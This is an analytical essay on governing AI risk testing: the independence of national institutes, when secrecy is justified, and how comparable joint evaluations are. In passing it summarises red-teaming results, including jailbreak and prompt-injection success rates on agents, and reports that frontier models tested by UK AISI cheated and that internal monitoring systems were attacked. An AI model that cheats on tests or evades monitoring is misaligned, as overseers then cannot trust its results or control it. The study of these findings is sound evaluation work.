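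- **Methods.** After UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, other countries wanted to learn from its work. Britain promised to publish advice on evaluation for a July meeting of the institutes, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).
- **Verdicts.** An institute can tell its partners that a model has passed a danger threshold without showing them the questions, though the partners then have to take its word.

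A public test can sometimes substitute for a secret one. For example, a national institute might give 20 models both a classified set of questions and a set based on published science. If the models rank in nearly the same order on both, other countries can use the published set as a rough guide without seeing the secret questions. The published set becomes unreliable once developers train their models on it, so the institute would have to repeat the comparison every few months. To use this method, an international body needs only the published set and one member willing to check it against classified questions.

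### A neutral body for rival countries

Frazier expects governments that distrust the United States to accept findings more readily from an international group. A neutral body might also get access to unreleased models from both China and American companies. China is unlikely to give an American agency that access, and American companies will not give it to a Chinese one.

A government can trust a body to judge fairly without trusting it to keep a secret. Including Chinese scientists would make the body's findings more credible in Beijing but would make Washington less willing to give it access to American models. The export letter of June 2026 was based on the risk that Fable and Mythos might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China. Giving a laboratory with Chinese staff early access to Mythos would come very close to what the letter was meant to prevent.

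Supporters of a neutral body could reply that testers do not need a copy of the model. The company can keep it on its own machines and let testers send it questions, so a hostile member would have nothing to steal. Theft is a real worry. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, says AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. But anyone who can send questions to a hacking model can use it to hack, and the Commerce Department treated remote use as an export.

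If the US government withheld models from Britain, with which it shares intelligence, it would be very unlikely to give them to a body that answered partly to its rivals. McBride suggests that the US government could see even a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

A more modest body might still work. Experts from many countries could write the tests and agree on the scoring, and each country's own institute could then run them on domestic models and report the scores. Rivals would have to trust one another's institutes not to cheat, though they could reduce that risk by keeping the final choice of questions secret until the day of the test and letting foreign observers watch. The body could also test open-weight models from any country without permission. Those findings would lag the frontier by months, but rivals would still have reason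 to want them because they would cover abilities that anyone with enough chips can already use.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

The deepest access of 2026 went to METR, a private non-profit group that tests AI models. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. These assessors may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

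This kind of access lets evaluators answer questions that they cannot answer by testing a finished model, such as how staff respond to a warning or how much of the research AI now does. But the company decides whether to grant it, who the evaluators are and what they may see. In Parliament on 30 November, the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted "a lot of the evidence" that an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

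Governments could make this access a legal right. In reply to Byrne, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Britain would need a new law to require this. The EU already has part of the legal basis, because the AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It could choose people from METR or a similar group, who know the companies well, and the company would have no say in the choice.

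## Freedom from political and commercial pressure

Access to a model helps the public only if researchers may publish what they find. Frazier expects an international body to be freer to publish than a national or subnational one, because governments usually want their own research bodies to promote innovation as well. He treats independence mainly as freedom from having to promote innovation and from corporate funders. But governments and companies can also control research in other ways, and a body may be free from some kinds of control but not others.

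### Five powers over a research body

Those who set a research body's agenda can keep researchers away from a subject, and those who appoint and dismiss its leaders can choose people who will do what they want without being told. A funder can threaten to cut the budget, an official whose approval is required can hold back a finished report, and a company can refuse to let anyone test its model. Outsiders can check laws, budgets and lists of publications to find out who holds most of these powers.

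The table covers one body at each level. CERN stands for the international level because the Network has no laboratories of its own.

| Power | CalCompute (US state) | US testing centre (national) | CERN (international) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | State law, then whoever allots machine time | Commerce Department and White House | Council of member governments |
| Appointing and dismissing | Executive and legislature share appointments to the design group | Commerce Department | Council |
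| Paying | Nobody yet | Congress | Member governments, through dues |
| Stopping publication | Nobody in particular, since users would publish their own work | White House officials, according to press reports | Nobody in general, but members may withhold security information |
| Consenting to tests | Developers, except for open-weight models | Developers, except for open-weight models | Nobody, since CERN owns its machines |

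Of the models compared, CERN is the best protected from outside pressure. Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, argues that CERN's legal status and direct government contributions shield it from political pressure better than even national laboratories are shielded. But an AI body would have to ask companies for much of what it wanted to study, whereas CERN has its own collider.

CalCompute is harder to judge because it does not exist yet. Frazier fears that private donors could attach conditions to their gifts. If the cluster opens, professors and non-profit groups will run their own projects on it, so there will be no single report for an official to suppress. Whoever allocates computing time would have more influence. The federal government could also put pressure on CalCompute, since SB 53 gives preference to the University of California as the host, and in 2025 the government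 suspended research grants at the university's Los Angeles campus.

### The US testing centre from 2024 to 2026

The centre began by testing American models and telling the public about it. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, as UK AISI reported at the time.

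The centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. NIST now expects it to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China among the centre's five focus areas. These tasks give the centre a reason to find Chinese models worse than American ones, whether or not it acts on that reason.

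The centre's third name means less because it was part of a government-wide change. At the end of September 2026, President Trump announced that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government then adopted the term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

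Under its second name, the centre published evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction reportedly came amid growing fear that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

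A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, so a dispute over who should do the work may have mattered as well as security.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and that the centre had usefully exposed weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible", which is milder than his press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

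Publication resumed, at least in part. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later it released a joint report with the British institute on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. In the autumn it also issued a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft on uplift. ABC News was therefore wrong to say in November that the centre no longer published its research.

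The most recent evaluation on NIST's list devoted to an American company's model dates from late 2024, so the gap in such evaluations began before the instruction. The White House may have stopped some of the centre's planned reports, for example on Mythos, but it did not end a regular series about American models. The change of remit in 2025, or the terms on which companies share their models, could explain the gap equally well.

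Some results for American models are still published as comparisons for Chinese models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and about as good at cyber operations as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The text does not name those American models, which the testers ran with safeguards switched off. This presumably required the developers' help, and so gave American companies some say over even a report on a Chinese competitor.

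The evidence points to bias in which models the reports cover rather than in what they find. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. The British institute put its name to the Kimi K3 results. Still, a reader who sees only reports on Chinese models may misjudge where the danger lies.

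In October the White House moved to take closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in *The Information*, reported a plan to transfer three senior officials from the centre to the White House, to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the same story, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Budd had appealed to people who were already running the centre, one of whom had reportedly stopped the reports.

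This closeness would hurt the centre's credibility even if nobody interfered with its tests. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and that the Defense Secretary then declared the company a "supply chain risk". If the centre now published a damning report on an Anthropic model, readers would have trouble telling whether the model was dangerous or the company was out of favour with the government.

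### When secrecy is justified

The security argument is a serious one, because the results of AI risk research can help people misuse models. A transcript of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows other attackers how to repeat it. A novice who sees a list of the steps in making a toxin that a model got right learns which of its answers to trust. Even a ranking of models with no further detail helps criminals choose which one to use.

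Testers also need to keep their questions secret so that the test stays useful. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry benchmark with the US centre, told FedScoop that models become overfitted to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test's questions instead of the skill it is supposed to measure.

None of this requires researchers to keep their results secret. Scale withheld the test data for DualChem, which has 600 questions, but described its findings from about 30 frontier models. The best models answered roughly 67 per cent correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. That result is worrying, and a government can act on it, but it gives readers no chemical knowledge they could misuse. The Kimi K3 report likewise stated that the model had completed the simulated attack in one of ten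 attempts, without describing how.

The fear of helping attackers also fits poorly with what the centre has published since June. The centre publicly ranked GLM-5.3, which anybody with enough chips can run, as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities. That ranking is much more useful to a criminal than a score for Mythos, since Anthropic gave the public version of that model extra safeguards.

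Officials could defend the different treatment because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a public warning at least helps defenders. A company can repair a closed model before attackers learn of the fault. That is a good reason to delay publishing the result until the repair is made, but not to withhold it permanently. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a testing institute could set a similar deadline.

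The same official usually judges whether a finding is dangerous and whether it is embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led the official to withhold a report. A rule could require each report to be published after a fixed period unless an official gives a legislative committee a written reason for withholding it. This would not prevent every abuse, but it would leave a record of who blocked which report.

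### UK AISI and its ministry

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 inside its technology ministry, which also promotes the AI industry. It did so without an Act of Parliament and can change the remit without one. In February 2025 the minister then in charge, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. It announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic the same day.

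The British institute is formally about as exposed to political pressure as the American one, but it has published much more about American models. It released its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities on 13 April 2026. In July, while the US centre was reporting on Chinese models, UK AISI reported that every frontier model it tested had cheated, and published lessons from attacking AI companies' internal monitoring systems. It has also compared Chinese models with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex by name.

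This good record depends on the choices of ministers, and Britain could protect it better without moving the research to an international body. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the British government's economic forecasts, has complete legal discretion over how it works. The finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Parliament could give UK AISI the same protection, though the institute would still need the consent of American companies.

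Commercial pressure on UK AISI comes mostly from its need for access. The government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and the institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. The institute learns things from joint work that it could not learn from outside, but its researchers could lose a joint publication if it published a harsh report on one of DeepMind's models.

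Its core budget is public, and the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 comes from the Treasury. But HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the wider security package partly as a way to give investors confidence, so Frazier's complaint that national research bodies have to serve innovation also applies to Britain, though less strongly than to CalCompute or the American centre.

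#### What OpenAI and Anthropic are giving

On the same day, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of this is cash. The totals alone could therefore give the misleading impression that the companies are paying two thirds of the cost of public research into their own products.

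Credits cost a company less than their face value. If providing one pound's worth of use costs 40 pence, £200 million in credits costs the donors £80 million, or less if the laboratory does not use them all. Credits cannot pay salaries, so the companies could not leave staff unpaid by withdrawing their support. They would still have a subtler influence, because a laboratory with large credits for two companies' models will tend to build its methods around those models, which would make leaving expensive.

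The laboratory will begin by using AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, rather than mainly testing AI. A company that helps to pay for this work has no obvious reason to fear the results. The laboratory's mission is broad enough for it also to study whether its donors' models help people make pathogens, and that would create a conflict of interest. UK AISI, a separate organisation, already runs such tests.

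The Cabinet Office promises that the laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation, with advisers from universities, industry and charities. In October it did not say who would appoint the director or whether the companies could review findings before publication. These decisions will affect the laboratory's independence more than its legal form will.

### Whether an international body would be freer

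Frazier's best argument for an international body is that no single member could tell it to promote that member's own industry. Because it would have many funders, it could also survive angering one of them, as CERN could.

Member governments can still put strong pressure on international bodies. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped funding it, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the international body that inspects chemical weapons. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then he had a successor. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports. The United States opposed the UN's AI panel from the start.

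Whether a larger membership makes a body freer depends on the rule for approving reports. Suppose each of 25 member governments has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a given report, independently of the others. If any member can block the report, the chance that it is published is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for an institute under one such government. If blocking a report takes a majority, the body will almost always publish. If the director can publish without the members' approval, the members cannot block a report, but they could still exert pressure through their choice of the next director.

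Frazier does not specify a rule of this kind, and his proposal is also weak on donor influence. He warns that donors could steer CalCompute's users, yet he imagines an international initiative with money from "governments, private institutions, and a litany of other stakeholders". A gift from an AI company raises the same concern for an international body as for a Californian one.

He also expects the initiative to publish freely because it would be "unconcerned with trade secrets and state secrets". That would be true only if it held no secrets. It would have to promise companies confidentiality to test unreleased models, and promise governments the same to use classified knowledge about weapons. It could publish everything it knew about open-weight models and the published literature, which is a strong reason to have such a body for that work. For closed models, it would have to accept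 confidentiality in exchange for access, as UK AISI does, and would have less to offer companies than UK AISI has.

### Several publishers or one protected one

Every arrangement leaves somebody able to suppress a finding, so it may be safer to have several bodies that answer to different governments. Suppose each of three national institutes has a 30 per cent chance of having to keep a given finding secret, while one well-protected international body has a 5 per cent chance. If the three governments decide independently, the chance that all three institutes must keep it secret is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. The public would then be slightly more likely to learn of the finding from the three institutes than from the international body.

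The advantage disappears quickly if governments act together. If all three always follow the same lead, the chance of silence is 30 per cent. The two arrangements break even when governments move together in only about 8 per cent of cases and decide independently in the rest. If the international body is less well protected and has a 15 per cent chance of silence, the break-even point rises to 45 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the choice depends on how closely governments copy or obey one another and how well the single body is protected.

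The US government's instruction in June 2026 restrained its own institute but did not stop UK AISI from publishing about American models. In September, however, the White House asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI, which delayed the British institute's work. The White House could have made the same request about a single international body. Neither separate national institutes nor an international body would therefore offer much protection from Washington's pressure over unreleased American models.

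Having several bodies publish evaluations works well for open-weight models. Three evaluated GLM-5.3, and no government in Washington, London or Beijing could have stopped them all. The US centre's assessment appeared on 17 September. Twelve days later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

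Having many institutes does not help with a subject that all their governments neglect. Within a few months of each other in 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names and put more weight on national security. If every national institute concentrates on weapons and hacking, research on biased decisions or harm to teenagers will depend on universities, non-profit groups and perhaps US states.

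Cooperation can also reduce the number of independent publishers. A joint report such as the one on Kimi K3 is more believable because two governments back it, but if each partner must approve the text, either can block it. Institutes could avoid this by agreeing before testing that each may publish its own version if the other withdraws.

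## Duplicate testing and comparable results across jurisdictions

Having several research bodies protects the public only if they find different things or can check one another's work. The value of adding another therefore depends largely on how closely it resembles the existing ones. If these bodies repeat the same tests, they waste money, and if they use different methods, nobody can compare their results. Both problems are forms of research fragmentation, which is a separate issue from differing laws.

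### The chance that somebody finds a flaw

Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one team has a 40 per cent chance of finding. If three teams look and their misses are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78.4 per cent. If the three always miss the same things, the chance stays at 40 per cent despite the expense of two more teams.

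Even when teams work independently, each additional team soon adds little. The third raises the chance of finding the flaw by 14.4 percentage points, but the tenth raises it by only 0.4. In June 2026, Germany decided to add an institute to the more than ten that already exist. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that the government has yet to settle much of what the German institute will do. If it joined all the others in looking for the same flaw in the same model, it would largely waste its money.

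Teams that have had no contact can still miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for everybody to find. Suppose each team has a 70 per cent chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the flaws and a 10 per cent chance in the other half. The average is still 40 per cent, but three separate teams together now find only about 62 per cent of flaws. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson observed something similar in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

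AI testers have more in common than those students had. They run the same public benchmarks with the same free software, usually Inspect from Britain or Moonshot from Singapore. They often have a language model grade the answers, and several institutes may use the same one. A fault in any of these tools affects every team that relies on it.

A team can also report a flaw that does not exist. If each of the three teams has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. Governments could wait until two teams report the same flaw, which would bring false alarms below 1 per cent. But at least two of the three would find a real flaw only 35 per cent of the time, so governments would learn of it less often than if they relied on a single team.

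The teams do better to search separately and then check one another's findings, since a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. If a team that knows where to look can confirm a real flaw 90 per cent of the time, the three teams will find and confirm it about 71 per cent of the time, and will still accept a false alarm in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Checking requires each team to be able to repeat another's tests, so the teams need comparable methods to get the full benefit of working independently.

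### The Network's joint tests

Six months after the announcement in Seoul, the members formally launched the Network in San Francisco with a *Mission Statement* (2024). They have since published three joint tests, mainly to compare methods and secondarily to judge the models.

#### Three institutes and one model, 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They used three public benchmarks, at least two of which were probably too easy to say much about a good model. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores, in per cent:

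| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. The duplication was useful because Singapore, testing alone, would have had little reason to doubt its first score.

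In the reading test, the British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. Nobody made a mistake, but the American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Each team reported a margin of error of less than half a point, which covered chance variation but not the choice of method. If Britain had tested one model and the United States another, readers would have concluded that the second was much better, even if the two were equally capable.

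The United States also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

#### Ten languages, 2025

The next exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK examined two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The United States is not among the named participants. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick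 a model into ignoring its instructions.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones on their own systems. On average, people judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to trick the models. In Japan's own tests, these attempts worked on one model 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English, so a team testing only in English would have seriously underestimated the weakness.

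A third language model graded the answers, and native speakers who checked its grades disagreed with 19 per cent of them in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 11 per cent in Mandarin. The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one set of Japanese answers, the grader passed 59 of the 111 that people found unacceptable across the two models. If every institute had relied on that grader alone, they would all have missed the same 59 answers.

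Human reviewers were also inconsistent. French and English reviewers sometimes graded similar answers differently, and some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Translation changed some of the questions. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it. Local law can also change what a prompt measures. A request for a T. S. Eliot poem tests respect for copyright only where the poem is still under copyright, and in Canada the copyright had expired.

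Even so, when grades differed between English and another language, the model had actually given a different answer more than 80 per cent of the time. Institutes could therefore share a definition of an acceptable answer without assuming that every prompt means the same thing everywhere.

#### AI agents, 2025

In July 2025 the Network published its largest joint test, on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction.

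Averaged over the languages, the agents behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks with one model and 23 per cent with the other. Two grading models disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Seah and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences, since 2 percentage points amount to about three tasks.

A higher score did not always mean a safer model. On tasks with innocent users, the weaker model scored higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thinks this was because the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. Two institutes could therefore report the same pass rate even if one tested a cautious model and the other tested a model that was not competent enough to follow the malicious instructions.

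The British institute led the cybersecurity part. It ran these tests with two other members, the EU's AI Office and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models 119 hacking exercises from two collections, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings to see which ones affected the results.

The choice of collection mattered most. More randomness in the output made one model less successful but hardly affected the other. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling an agent's token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. These models were fairly weak, and a stronger one might make better use of the extra tokens. But the results suggest that institutes don't need to standardise every setting.

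The tests also had faults that adding more institutes would not have corrected. In one collection, some files were missing or wrong, and the agents encountered such problems in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The testers found these problems by examining the transcripts. The exercises were still solvable, but the problems may have lowered the success rates. For the other collection, all three institutes used software written by the US testing centre. Sharing it saved work, but any mistake in it would have affected all their results.

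### What the members agreed in 2026

The Network dropped "AI Safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The coordinator helps shape the common work but does not run the other institutes.

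In February 2026 the members published what they agreed on about automated evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Report the methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- Test either a model's best performance or its expected performance in use, depending on the purpose.
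- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
- State the uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

A good laboratory would probably accept all of this anyway. If the three institutes had followed the list in 2024, they would still have reported different reading scores, but readers would have known that the American institute had come closer to measuring the model's best performance.

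The members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to do first when money is short, which findings to keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it.

The Network followed this in July with its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which makes a useful distinction between how answers are graded and how they are obtained. Grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. The instructions given to the model may vary if the aim is to learn the most it can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

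A common way of inflating a score is to improve the prompts on the same questions used for the final result, because the prompts may then suit only those questions. To avoid this, the document suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 100 questions, a team might use 3 to explore, 75 to refine the prompts and the remaining 22 only for the final test. The team should also record the model version, the company running the model, the settings and the full logs, so that others can trace a difference in results, as the three institutes did in 2024.

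Much AI risk research falls outside the guidance, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of how a model tends to behave, such as UK AISI's study of cheating. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and a small difference in scores can lead to a large political disagreement at that stage.

Members divided some of the remaining work, so no institute had to write all three of the papers summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole products. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous data and attack methods. France advised institutes with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform, and to start with a light version of the test. The members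 plan to work on agents next.

### Who is missing

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The most important country missing is China, whose companies make many of the best open-weight models. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the Network left China out at the start. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's counterpart to the safety institutes.

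The members test Chinese models and the Chinese language without a Chinese institute among them. In the 2025 language test, Australia assessed the Mandarin answers and Canada the Cantonese ones. In the test of agents, the grading models were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. A team in China could help show whether this was due to the language, the grading models or the people who checked them. Chinese testers are also likely to use different models and data and to look for flaws in different places, so they would probably find more new flaws than another European institute.

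*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that the United States and its allies will be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. It suggests making selected Chinese researchers or organisations observers or associate members. Either status would be enough for some joint tests. The first two exercises used open-weight models and mostly public questions, so Chinese participants would have learned few secrets.

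The politics are harder. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is unlikely to welcome a scoring method presented in those terms. But the two countries have started to talk about AI, as *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in September. Comparing scores on an open-weight model would be a modest thing for them to try.

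### Glyphosate

Chemical regulators have faced the same problem for longer. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later agreed with EFSA.

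People often attribute the conflict to the difference between hazard and risk. A substance is a hazard if it can cause cancer at some dose. Its risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people receive. IARC assesses hazards, and warns that it may list a substance even if the risk in normal use is very low.

| Body | Question about cancer | Studies considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Hazard | Public only | Probably a cause |
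| EFSA, 2015 | Hazard, as part of a wider risk review | Public and manufacturers' own | Unlikely |
| WHO and UN food agency panel, 2016 | Risk from food | Public and manufacturers' own | Unlikely |
| EPA, 2017 | Likelihood at relevant human doses | Public and manufacturers' own | Not likely |

The different questions may explain most of the gap between IARC and the food panel, which both involve the WHO. Glyphosate could be a hazard to someone who sprays it for years and still pose no real risk to someone who eats bread. The different questions also explain part of the gap between IARC and the EPA, but almost none of the gap between IARC and the EU, because EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency also assessed the hazard. The chemicals agency decided in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

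Part of that gap arose because IARC uses only studies that outsiders can read, while the regulators also used confidential studies from manufacturers. The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the studies of genetic damage that IARC and the EPA relied on. About 70 per cent of the published studies in IARC's review found damage, compared with about 1 per cent of the manufacturers' studies in the EPA's review. Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer, but the contrast is too large to ignore. IARC also gave more weight to the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals besides glyphosate.

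The experts also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. In certain mouse studies, tumours became more common as the dose rose, a trend IARC considered important. EFSA gave more weight to direct comparisons between treated and untreated mice, which showed no statistically significant difference, and to the fact that the extra tumours appeared only at very high doses. The two bodies might still have disagreed if they had used the same studies.

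California law requires warnings about chemicals that IARC identifies as causes of cancer, so the state added glyphosate to its list in 2017. A federal judge blocked the glyphosate warning in 2018, before it took effect, and made the order permanent in 2020. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2023, ruling that the state could not force companies to make such a scientifically disputed statement. Shoppers would probably have understood the warning as a statement about risk, although it was based on a finding about hazard.

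The disagreement over glyphosate was expensive, but it also exposed weaknesses in the regulators' work. In 2022 an appeals court rejected the EPA's finding on cancer, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. After a public campaign, the EU changed its food law to make manufacturers' safety studies generally public. A single world agency would have avoided the conflict, but outsiders would have had less reason to examine its evidence.

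### Shared scoring and separate searches

An AI institute that removes a model's safeguards and looks for its best performance is studying something like a hazard, while one that tests the public version under ordinary conditions is closer to measuring risk. Both are worth doing, but if one institute reports that a model "can" help an attacker and another that it "does not", politicians may think the scientists disagree. Institutes therefore need shared terms for what they are testing, shared grading rules and a shared way of recording their methods. A government that attaches a legal duty to a score also needs to know which of the two the score measures.

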